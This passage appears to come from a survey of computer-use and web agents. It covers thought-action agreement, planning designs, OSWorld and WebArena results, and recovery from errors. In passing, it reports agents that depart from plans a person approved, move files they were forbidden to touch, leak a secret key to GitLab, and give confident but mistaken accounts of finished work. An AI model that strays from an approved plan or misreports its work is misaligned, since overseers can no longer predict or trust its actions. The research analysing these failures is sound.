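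The researchers also measured how often the action matched the thought on recorded AndroidControl steps, whether or not either was correct. With only the overall goal in the prompt, PACT raised agreement from 83.7% to 89.7%. Part of that rise comes from leaving out steps that the scoring program could not compare, which were more common with PACT. As a share of all 8,444 steps, agreement rose from 81.5% to 83.4%.

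A smaller test gives clearer evidence of repair. The researchers found 23 steps on which the ordinary agent had written a valid plan and then launched an app instead of following it. They gave each agent the same screen and the exact text of that plan, and had it produce only the action. The ordinary agent got 13 of the 23 right, and the PACT agent got all 23. The fair baseline is 13 rather than zero, because the researchers had chosen only steps that the ordinary agent originally got wrong. Both versions with repair but no protection matched or nearly matched PACT, so this improvement comes from the repair.

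Protecting correct plans seems to help when the agent must write the plan as well as act on it. On 30 other steps where the ordinary agent had failed to carry out a valid plan, PACT produced a correct plan and a matching, valid action on 19. The version that repaired actions after correct plans but did not protect those plans did so on 13.

### A file system with changing locks

None of these experiments shows whether the thought caused the action. An agent might choose an action based on the screen and write a thought that happens to fit it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether the thought causes the action by controlling what the agent had written before it acted. Their agent reads text and types commands into a small simulated file system rather than operating a GUI.

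The system holds three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It sees the state of every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches one file's lock and reports which file it switched, but not whether that file is now locked. A file that starts unlocked is locked after one switch and unlocked again after two. The agent can always work out whether a file is locked from the history in its prompt, or use a turn to check.

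Mouseli and Moayedi ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 500 episodes of up to eight turns under each condition. They counted the attempts to move or delete a file that was available to move, and recorded how many of those files were locked.

| Condition | Attempts on a locked file |
|---|---|
| Acting directly | 22.8% |
| A new thought each turn, old thoughts deleted | 1.9% |
| A new thought each turn, old thoughts kept | 1.4% |

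Writing thoughts cut violations by about 21 percentage points, and keeping earlier thoughts cut them by only another half a point. The agent also completed the whole task more often, in 76% of episodes with thoughts and 44% without, so it did not reduce violations by doing less. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, showed the same pattern: it committed violations on 15.2% of attempts when acting directly and 3.4% to 4.8% with thoughts.

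Keeping the agent's old thoughts mattered more in longer episodes. In episodes with sixteen turns and seven switches, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped when the agent acted directly at a point in a run where it had previously been reasoning. Across 400 such decisions, violations fell from 21 to five, though partly because the agent tried to move fewer files.

This fits the result in OpenCUA, where putting old thoughts back into the history did not help. But the file-system agent also kept every observation, so it could always work out the locks again. Old thoughts may matter more for GUI agents that discard old screenshots.

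### Notes that go out of date

A kept thought can also be wrong by the time the agent reads it. The agent often wrote a short note alongside its commands, such as "beta.log is unlocked". Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 points when such a note was correct and the file was ready to move. They then announced a switch that locked the file, and compared the agent's next command with and without the announcement. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file.

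| Condition | No switch (move is safe) | After the switch (move breaks the rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting directly, no notes | 10 of 75 | 10 of 75 |
| Acting directly, with notes | 36 of 75 | 31 of 75 |
| New thought, no notes | 36 of 75 | 19 of 75 |
| New thought, with notes | 52 of 75 | 21 of 75 |

When acting directly, the agent made 31 unsafe moves with notes and 10 without. Without notes, it moved the file just as rarely when moving was safe, so the lower figure does not mean that it had noticed the switch. With notes, it moved the file more often whether or not moving was safe, and it barely reacted to the announcement. Only a new thought changed its response much.

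Even then, the agent with notes moved the locked file 21 times. In all 21 cases, the same file had been switched earlier in the episode, and the agent had lost track of the number of switches in its written thought. The researchers then numbered the announcements, for example "Event after command 4", and added a sentence saying that each was a separate event. In a new comparison, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13. Numbering did not clearly help the agent that acted directly, which suggests that the labels helped by making the events easier to reason about.

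A GUI agent can face the same problem. The thought "The file has not been saved yet" may be useful at one step but becomes misleading once the program saves the file automatically. An agent that writes a new thought at each step can correct this if the new screen shows the change and the agent notices it.

### Changing what the thought says

Writing a thought also gives the model more computation before it acts, whatever the words mean. To separate this effect from that of the words' meaning, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved histories, inserted different texts before the next command and let Qwen3-8B continue.

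| Text before the command | Attempts to move or delete a file | Attempts on a locked file |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 21 |
| A row of dots as long as its own thought | 58 | 27 |
| A thought written for a different history | 28 | 23 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 101 | 32 |
| Its own thought | 52 | 3 |

The dots did not help, so extra length alone cannot explain the benefit. More surprisingly, the agent still tried to move or delete locked files 32 times when it had the correct table, which listed every lock. In the original episodes, too, when the agent acted directly, most of its violations on log files involved files that the history still plainly listed as locked. The agent's own thoughts kept track of the locks and also connected each one to what the task allowed.

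The researchers next made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, and Qwen3-8B wrote a thought for each version. With the matching thought, the agent never moved the locked file but moved the unlocked one in 45 of 114 pairs. When the researchers swapped the thoughts within each pair, the agent moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With the thought held fixed, the agent's choice of whether to move the file differed between the two histories in at most two pairs.

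The same happened when the agent had to take a later switch into account. In 122 further pairs, Qwen3-8B moved a locked file 4 times with its own thought and 39 times with the swapped one. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in the first test, but in the second it rarely moved the file with either thought.

The agent seemed to follow the plan in the thought more than the facts stated in it. When the researchers changed only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in statements about the file, the agent's choice about whether to move the file changed in only one pair. One edited thought from Qwen3.5-9B listed a file as unlocked but still ended with a decision not to touch it, and the agent left it alone.

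### Choosing an action and carrying it out

The two experiments seem at first to conflict. In the file system, the agent followed a supplied thought even when it contradicted the history, but on phones, agents often wrote the right thought and then took a different action.

Part of the explanation is how much work remains after the thought. Once an agent has decided to move beta.log, it only has to type "mv beta.log". A phone agent that has decided to tap a button still has to work out where on the screen to tap, a step called grounding. In one example from Cai and colleagues, an agent correctly chose a button marked "View results", but the grounding failed and its click landed on a clothing size.

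Launching an app instead of tapping "+" is a different failure, because the agent did not attempt the planned action. Most of the mismatches Cai and colleagues counted were of this kind. For the ordinary agent on AndroidControl, 1,279 of 1,339 involved the wrong type of action or the wrong direction. Their scoring program probably missed many misplaced clicks, since it could compare positions only when the thought gave coordinates. Still, the count shows that more accurate clicking would not eliminate all the mismatches. Habits from training may lead the agent to act against its thought, for example if many recorded tasks begin by launching an app.

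The test with 23 supplied thoughts links the two lines of evidence. Like the swaps, it fixed the thought and observed the action. The ordinary phone agent carried out the plan in 13 cases, and in all 23 after training on repaired actions. A thought can therefore guide the choice of action without fully controlling it. Training can strengthen that influence, which makes correct thoughts more useful but also increases the danger from mistaken ones.

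## Planning once or deciding at every step

A model may not follow its own thought even in the next action. A plan has to guide many actions, and the model writes it before seeing most of the pages it covers. An agent in a ReAct loop instead chooses each action from the latest page, but it must process every page and may lose track of the whole task. Researchers have tried several other arrangements on web tasks.

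### Five ways to run a task

In a plain or "flat" ReAct loop, the model sees a new page before every action:

```
repeat until done:
    page = observe()
    execute(model(task, history, page))
```

In plan-and-execute, a planner writes all the steps first and a separate executor carries them out:

```
plan = planner(task, start_page)
for step in plan:
    repeat until step is done:
        page = observe()
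        execute(executor(task, step, page))
```

The executor sees each new page and can use it to find a button, but the list of steps doesn't change. In the earlier task of turning off comment emails, the list would have no step for leaving the Email page.

A third arrangement lets the planner see what happened after each step and change the rest of the plan:

```
plan = planner(task, start_page)
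while plan has steps left:
    result = carry_out(next step)
    plan = replanner(task, plan, result)
```

In search, the planner writes several competing plans, and a judge picks the best of the finished runs:

```
for plan in planner(task, several different plans):
    reset the website
    runs.add(carry_out(plan))
return judge(task, runs)
```

The agent sees new pages during each run, but the planner has already written every plan by then. One plan might try Email and another Notifications. Running several whole plans requires a site that can be reset to its starting state, which is possible on test sites but often not with a real account. Other agents search over single actions instead. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) describes WebPilot, which builds a tree whose nodes are states of the website and whose branches are actions.

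The last arrangement, compile-and-execute, has the model write a program before it sees any content from the site:

```
program = compiler(task, site_functions)
run(program)
```

Pages can then supply values, such as a price, and determine which of the program's branches runs, but they cannot add actions to the program.

### Search compared with a flat loop

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) compares the first four arrangements and a hierarchical one, which splits a task into subgoals and each subgoal into smaller jobs. One of its tests is WebArena, which uses working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab.

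The researchers compared three conditions, using the same model and available actions in each. In the first, the agent ran a flat loop. In the second, the model declared one of four planning patterns (fixed, revised, hierarchical or search) and wrote a plan, which was included in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct loop. In the third, a program ran the agent according to the declared pattern. The researchers also ran every task with every pattern, regardless of what the model had declared, so that a poor choice of pattern would not hide the pattern's own effect.

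The table gives the percentage of 204 WebArena tasks completed, averaged over three repeats. The models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and Google's Gemma-4-26B.

| Arrangement | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat loop | 45.5 | 33.2 | 31.8 |
| Flat loop with a plan in the prompt | 47.2 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| Fixed plan | 37.2 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| Revised plan | 38.9 | 31.5 | 36.4 |
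| Hierarchical plan | 53.7 | 39.5 | 37.8 |
| Search | 58.0 | 57.7 | 30.6 |
| Three flat runs, one chosen by a judge | 45.2 | 38.6 | not reported |
| At least one success in three flat runs | 59.4 | 54.8 | not reported |

Search did best for DeepSeek and Qwen, but it also allowed several attempts at each task. The last two rows are controls for this. In the first control, the agent ran the flat loop three times, each from a reset site, and the same judge used in search picked one run. The judge uses a list of criteria based only on the task and has no information about which runs succeeded.

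For DeepSeek, having a judge choose among three runs brought no improvement, with 45.2% of tasks completed compared with 45.5% for a single run. At least one of the three runs succeeded on 59.4% of tasks, slightly more than search completed, so the flat loop could often produce a successful run. The judge was no better than random choice at finding it.

The control is not perfectly matched to search, which averaged 4.00 runs per task for DeepSeek and 3.76 for Qwen, against three in the control. But since DeepSeek gained nothing from three judged runs, a fourth would probably not have closed a gap of 12.8 points, or about 26 tasks. The different plans must have produced more successful runs or made the successful ones easier for the judge to recognise. Oota and colleagues do not report how often at least one of the search runs succeeded, which would help to separate these explanations.

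If the agent tries all four patterns on each task and any success counts, DeepSeek completes 73.6% of WebArena tasks. Repeated attempts are enough to explain this result, since running search three times gives 74.4% by the same count. The result therefore doesn't show that different tasks need different patterns.

The models were also poor at choosing a pattern for a particular task. With the pattern it declared for each task, DeepSeek completed 46.0% of tasks. Shuffling the same declarations among the tasks would have given an expected 47.7%.

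### Why search did not help on Mind2Web

On Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks from many websites, DeepSeek completed 5.8% of 1,341 tasks with a flat loop, 5.9% with three runs and a judge, and 5.7% with search. Search raised Qwen's completion rate from 4.2% to 5.2%.

The type of test is one likely reason. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* that Mind2Web scores whether an agent predicts the next action in a recording, not whether it completes the goal. It is a static benchmark, so it gives no credit for a different route that works. Trying several plans is more useful on WebArena, which is interactive.

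Whole-task success on Mind2Web also requires every step to be right. Search raised DeepSeek's accuracy on single steps from 43.4% to 44.9%. If a task had five steps and errors were independent, its chance of getting all five right would rise only from

$$0.434^5 \approx 1.5\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.449^5 \approx 1.8\%.$$

Real errors are not independent, so the actual rates are higher, but a small gain still has a similarly small effect. Oota and colleagues add that errors in finding elements and choosing operations can outweigh any improvement in planning.

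Gemma's results do not fit this account well. It completed 14.7% of Mind2Web tasks with fixed plans and 5.1% in a flat loop, even though its accuracy on single steps was lower with fixed plans (34.7% against 39.5%). Because the tasks are recordings, nothing unexpected can happen to an agent that follows a fixed plan, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since the other two models gained nothing from fixed plans.

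### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

When the plan was only in the prompt, agents often departed from it. Oota and colleagues used fixed rules to match each declared step to the agent's actions. They counted a run as following the plan if every checkable step appeared in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

| Runs that followed the declared plan | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
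|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |

The paper's text gives a higher range for WebArena, 65.6% to 69.1%, than its table does. The models followed long plans less often. Qwen followed 59% of its four- and five-step WebArena plans but only 5% of those with more than ten steps. On Mind2Web, the three models followed 51% to 70% of plans declared as step-by-step but only 15% to 23% of those declared as hierarchical.

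These figures are approximate. Two people judged 100 runs of the household game ALFWorld and agreed on only 71. The rules' judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's judgments matched each other. There was no such check on web tasks.

Departing from a plan can also be the right decision, as when the agent in the comment-email task gave up on the Email page. But the figures show that a person who approves a plan cannot assume the agent will follow it.

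Oota and colleagues attribute their largest gains to programs that enforce the declared pattern. The WebArena results only partly support this. DeepSeek completed 47.2% of tasks with a plan in its prompt but 37.2% when a program made it follow a fixed plan in order. Enforcement had small effects on the other two models, helping Qwen and hurting Gemma. The large gains came from search, which adds attempts and a judge, and from hierarchical plans, which add many more model calls.

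Fixed plans are also enforced less strictly than the name suggests. The program controls which step the executor receives, but in the published prompts for ALFWorld and a programming test, each step is a hint that the executor should ignore if the task needs something else. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek completed every necessary step of its fixed plan on only 9.2% of tasks.

### Writing the plan once or rewriting it

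A stricter form of planning in advance lists every action before taking the first. An agent that works this way must stop or plan again from scratch if a page differs from the one it planned for. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, knew of no established web agent of this kind, so they built one. Their agent did well on technical measures, choosing the right element 89% of the time, but a step-by-step agent stayed closer to the routes people took and completed 38.41% of tasks overall.

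Zambrano and colleagues tested a looser form. Their planner wrote a list of subgoals from the task and the first screen, and an executor read this list alongside each new page. They compared this with an agent that wrote a new plan at every step. They ran each arrangement five times on each of 158 WebArena tasks that an agent without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. Each cell gives the number of tasks solved at least once, then the success rate on those tasks.

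| Model | Plan written once | Plan rewritten at every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 tasks, 42% | 8 tasks, 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4 tasks, 85% | 8 tasks, 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 tasks, 53% | 15 tasks, 39% |

Zambrano and colleagues conclude that agents are more consistent when they write a plan once. Qwen and Gemini were more consistent on the tasks they solved this way, but they solved fewer tasks. Multiplying the number of tasks solved by the consistency gives the average number of successes per run, which for Gemini was about 4.8 with one plan and 5.9 when it rewrote the plan.

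How the plan was written mattered at least as much. When the plan was a short narrative instead of a list, Gemini solved 12 tasks with 73% consistency, or about 8.8 per run. These counts are small, and the researchers tried four formats, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

They also credit planning with every success, because the agent without a planner had always failed these tasks. This claim is too strong, because an agent that solves a task 2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 25 times in a row ($0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$). With more attempts, the agent might have solved a few of these tasks without a plan.

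*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) provides another comparison, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks. The paper's external planner reads the latest page as well as the executed actions, so it can revise its plan during the task.

| Arrangement | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flat loop | 38.8% | 96,000 |
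| Flat loop, vote among 10 actions at each step | 43.2% | 920,000 |
| Flat loop, vote among 20 actions | 43.0% | 1.8 million |
| External planner | 38.8% | 104,000 |
| External planner, 2 plans with 4 actions each | 43.2% | 731,000 |
| External planner, 4 plans with 4 actions each | 43.0% | 1.4 million |

In the reported results, the planner increased token use by about 8% and left the success rate unchanged. This is weak evidence that the planner made no difference, because its three success rates match the flat loop's to the decimal, which may be a copying error. The single-plan agent's score on GoBrowse, an easier set of web tasks, is 82.4% in one table and 83.3% in another, and 83.3% is the flat loop's score in the first table.

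When Lee and colleagues had the model merge eight candidate plans over two rounds, success fell to 35.2%, and the method used 40 model calls per step. A better use of extra computation was to sample several actions at each step and ask the model to choose among them only when they disagreed. With five samples, this reached 47.9% using 405,000 tokens. That was the best of several settings tried on the same tasks, and the average across all settings was 45.6%.

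### The case for compile-and-execute

Piet and colleagues want web agents to write a program first and use a loop only when a task requires one. They give protection from hostile text as one reason, along with three practical ones.

A saved program can cost less to run than an agent in a loop because it doesn't have to call the model at every step. The agent has to interpret the page and work out each step again, even for a task it has done before. The program also follows the same instructions each time. A person or a checking tool can read the whole program before it touches an account, and it can't then depart from its instructions as the agents in Oota and colleagues' experiment departed from their plans.

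Six annotators went through WebArena's tasks to see how many would suit this approach. They asked whether someone could write a complete program for each task from the request and a description of the site's functions. They judged that 81% of the tasks needed no language model while the program ran. The other 19% needed one to interpret content, such as deciding whether a review is negative, but not to choose actions. The annotators found no task that required a new plan partway through.

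This is an estimate of what is possible, because the annotators assumed every site offered a complete and reliable set of functions, and the researchers did not run an agent. WebArena's forum software offers only 16 functions, enough for 33% of its 129 tasks.

A program can break when the page changes, so Piet and colleagues argue that it should call named functions instead of clicking. If the site provides the function, a new layout doesn't affect the program. If a developer built the function from browser clicks, a redesign may break it, but repairing the function fixes every program that uses it.

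The reply answers the objection only if someone maintains the functions. Piet and colleagues accept that functions built from clicks are brittle and may need expensive repairs after every change to the interface. Until a function is repaired, every program that depends on it may fail or click the wrong control.

Whether the program uses fewer tokens overall therefore depends on how often the site changes. Suppose that building the functions and the program takes two million tokens, and that the program then runs without a model. Lee and colleagues' flat loop uses 96,000 tokens per task, so its total would pass two million on the 21st run. If a redesign required the same building work again after every ten runs, the program would always use more tokens than the loop.

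Programs can also fail when the page has not changed. If the user asks for "furnture", a program may search for that word, find nothing and stop, while an agent in a loop can see the empty page and correct the spelling. Piet and colleagues suggest asking the user about unclear requests beforehand, writing recovery steps into the program, or preparing several versions of the program when running a task more than once does no harm.

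They still prefer ReAct for sites whose structure changes often, for tasks that require exploration, and for work across many sites that nobody has prepared. When a program fails in a way it has no instructions for, they would have it stop and report the error, or have the model write a new program without seeing the page's content. A third option is to switch to a ReAct loop, but only after the user agrees and with tighter limits, such as read-only access.

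## Long desktop tasks and recovery from errors

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil more of the later work. Current models complete most of the short tasks in OSWorld but fewer than half of the long ones in its 2026 successor, OSWorld 2.0.

### Scores on short and long tasks

OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks, such as changing the font throughout a document. When it launched in 2024, Xie and colleagues reported that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the scores that the OSWorld team has checked on the repaired version, released in July 2025. On that list, models first passed the human baseline on their own in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August. One agent that combines a model with other components and can run code reached 90.2%. The human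 figure predates the repairs, so the comparison with people is approximate.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent must read a policy document, find receipts in an email account and charges on a bank site, and submit an expense claim, while accounting for a new email that arrives as it works. If the evidence conflicts, it should ask the user, who is played by another model.

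A script compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. This gives two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average credit per task. At the June 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. The completed tasks account for 20.6 points of that partial score, so the average credit on the other tasks was

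$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43\%.$$

Newer models have raised both scores. The table combines results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, as it stood in early December 2026, with company results collected in Steel.dev's *osworld 2* tracker.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's authors |
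| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, another run | 44.3% | 77.7% | Listed by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not reported | 69.2% | Google, on a subset of tasks |

These rows do not form a ranking. Steel.dev warns that an August release changed both the tasks and the grading, and that companies used different subsets and graders. The two Opus 5 runs used the same effort setting, yet their full completion rates differ by 13 points. The higher rate, 44.33%, matches 43 out of 97 tasks but no whole number out of 108, so that run may have left some tasks out.

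Allowing more steps raised the partial score more than the full completion rate. When the limit went from 300 to 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its full completion rate rose only from 13.0% to 13.9%, or about one more task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and any error left in place ruins the task. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. At 99% reliability per step, the chance over 100 steps is

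$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Now suppose that the agent notices and fully undoes a share $r$ of its errors. The chance becomes

$$\left[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right]^n.$$

| Share of errors undone | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| Half | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 90% | 74% |

For an agent that is 99% reliable per step, undoing nine in ten errors has the same effect as raising reliability to 99.9%, except that undoing them takes extra steps.

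Attempts at recovery can also do damage. A hypothetical agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and undoes half of those errors. It also mistakes 5% of its correct steps for errors, and in a fifth of those cases its attempted fix ruins the task. Its chance of a lasting error at each step is $0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 0.015$. Over 100 steps it succeeds only 22% of the time, compared with 37% if it never tried to recover.

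The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much of the drop between the two benchmarks comes from length. Yuan and colleagues put Opus 4.8 at 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where runs average about 30 steps. On OSWorld 2.0, taking one action at a time, it averaged 190.5 steps. If the tasks differed only in length, it should complete

$$0.835^{190.5/30} \approx 32\%$$

of the longer ones, and it actually completed 18.5%. But Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, measured the same model at 77.3% on OSWorld-Verified, and starting from that figure the formula gives 19.5%. Length alone could therefore explain most of the drop.

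The results by task length partly support this. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that people finish in under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take people more than 163 minutes. But a success rate below 25% is low even for the shortest tasks. Some of these tasks are easy for a person but awkward for an agent, such as closing a pop-up that moves between screenshots. Others take the agent many steps. About four-fifths of the tasks that people finish within half an hour took the agents more than 150 steps on average.

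Yuan and colleagues read through the runs and found that agents could usually click and write code well enough but lost track of the task. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the approved vendors, but agents kept working from the earlier rules. Agents also lost details they had gathered early on when the only record was their own condensed reasoning, and they submitted forms without checking them.

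The researchers also classified what agents were doing in each five-step stretch of a run. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the effort for every model. Combined with the low completion rates, this suggests that agents missed many of their errors. The figure alone doesn't show that agents should spend more time on repairs, since an agent that made no mistakes would spend none.

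Agents can also fail to recognise that they have finished a task. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), whose tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals that must be completed in order, Claude Opus 5 sometimes kept taking irrelevant actions for more than 50 steps after completing every subgoal, which risks spoiling the finished work.

### Putting agents into error states

Ordinary runs don't show clearly whether an agent can recover, because agents make different mistakes at different points. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, created the mistakes deliberately. Their method, ReTrace, works as follows:

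1. Collect runs in which the agent completed a task on OSWorld or WindowsAgentArena, a similar test on Windows.
2. Replay each run's exact actions three times, and keep the run only if all three replays succeed. This removes tasks in which the software behaves unpredictably.
3. Choose a point in the run as the target, and replay the actions up to it.
4. Have the same model take a deliberately wrong action, or five in the longer tests. Keep the case only if the benchmark's script confirms that the task is no longer complete.
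5. Let the agent act from this error state for a limited number of steps.
6. Compare the resulting screen with the target screen, then replay the rest of the original actions. The agent has recovered only if the screens match almost exactly and the replay completes the task.

The final replay detects changes that the screen does not show. If the wrong action altered a hidden settings file, the remaining actions will fail even if the agent restores the screen perfectly.

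In the first test, the agents had their usual instructions and a record of everything that had happened, including the wrong action. The table shows how often they restored the target state on OSWorld.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

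The scoring may explain why Claude, GPT and Qwen did worse with more steps. An agent that closes the wrong menu at its first step and then continues with the task will be well past the target by its tenth, and ReTrace counts this as a failure. It also counts any recovery by another route as a failure. The agent in the earlier task of turning off comment emails recovered this way, going straight from the wrong page to the right one without returning to where it had been. The rates therefore show how often agents go back to an earlier state and stay there, and probably understate how often they could still have finished the task.

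Bang and colleagues compared the thoughts agents wrote after an error with the text of an instruction to recover, and found little similarity. This gives some independent support for the researchers' conclusion that agents rarely try to go back.

In the second test, the researchers told the agents to return to the target state and showed them a screenshot of it. Recovery rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. Agents evidently have some ability to undo mistakes that goes unused in ordinary work. Part of the gain must come from telling them exactly what the test rewards.

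General-purpose models gained the most. EvoCUA-32B, trained extensively on computer tasks, gained little on OSWorld. The researchers suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken the ability to go back. But UI-TARS-1.5-7B, also a specialised agent, recovered in 27% to 32% of short cases when told to, so specialised training does not always have this effect. The original UI-TARS was trained on corrected errors, which may have helped its successor.

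ReTrace's scoring also has limits. When ReTrace and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether an agent had recovered, human judges agreed with ReTrace 54% of the time, barely above chance. When the disagreement was with a version that didn't compare screens, they agreed with ReTrace 82% of the time.

### Whether recovery completes more tasks

To test how much perfect recovery would help, Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed and replayed its actions to return it to an earlier point in each run. From there, it succeeded within fewer attempts than when it restarted the task. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

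A real agent has to return to an earlier state by itself. In the full test, a second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked each step for errors and chose the state to return to. The agent then had ten steps to restore that state before continuing with the task. The table gives OSWorld success rates averaged over two runs, with the variation between runs.

| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
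| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 ± 0.7% | 71.8 ± 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8 ± 0.6% | 41.6 ± 4.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3 ± 1.6% | 15.7 ± 0.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9 ± 4.4% | 51.6 ± 2.5% |

None of these changes is large compared with the variation, but their directions match the arithmetic above, in which an agent that recovers badly can lose more than it gains. The clearest improvement came in a separate comparison of four ways to describe the target state to Qwen3.5-9B. When Qwen received the full history up to the target, its success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% over three runs. The other three descriptions gained less than two points each.

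Incomplete recovery can be worse than an obvious failure because the agent acts on the false assumption that it is back where it was. In one run, a terminal window covered the font menu after the recovery attempt, but the agent relied on its memory of the earlier screen and scrolled to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still open.

Some errors can't be undone on the computer. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab with a secret access key still in one of its files. Deleting the file afterwards would not help if someone had already copied the key.

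### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it fails the same tasks on every run or different ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent using GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on roughly 42% of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

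The researchers tested whether randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan might explain why results differed between runs. A model normally picks each word with some randomness, so they first made three smaller models always take the most probable word. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models still failed some tasks on one run that they completed on another.

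The next table shows what happened with larger models. Each figure is the percentage of tasks completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries, told only of the failure | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
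| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

Clearer instructions helped all three models. An OSWorld instruction can reasonably be read in several ways, but the script accepts only one, so an agent that reads it differently from run to run will sometimes fail. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the scripts to write the clearer versions. An agent in real use has no script to consult and would have to ask the user, which the simulated user in the retry test in effect allowed it to do. For GPT-5, one attempt with clear instructions was about as reliable as up to five retries without an explanation.

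Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude less reliable at first. The researchers suspect that the model reviewing the runs gave incomplete advice because Claude often used code to make changes that the reviewer could not see. They also told the reviewing model which runs had succeeded, information that would often be missing in practice.

### StateAct: working with the program's state

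A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, and the two look identical in a screenshot. In *StateAct*, Yang and colleagues write the screenshot as $o = f(s)$, where $s$ is the program's state, meaning its files, stored data and page structure. Different states can produce the same $o$, so better vision cannot always recover $s$. Code that opens the spreadsheet can read the formula directly.

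StateAct's main agent works mostly by writing code to read and edit files and search application data. It has no mouse or keyboard, so it passes jobs that need the screen, such as dragging an object or dismissing a dialog that code cannot reach, to a separate GUI agent. It did this on 28 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. Helper agents with their own contexts take on other subtasks, and a checklist stored outside the conversation preserves the plan when the main agent condenses its history.

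When the main agent reports that it has finished, another copy of the model checks the saved result. The checker receives the task and access to the machine but not the main agent's thoughts or explanation, so a confident but mistaken account cannot influence it. In one run, it found that only eight of 14 events were in the calendar. The main agent can correct its work up to three times.

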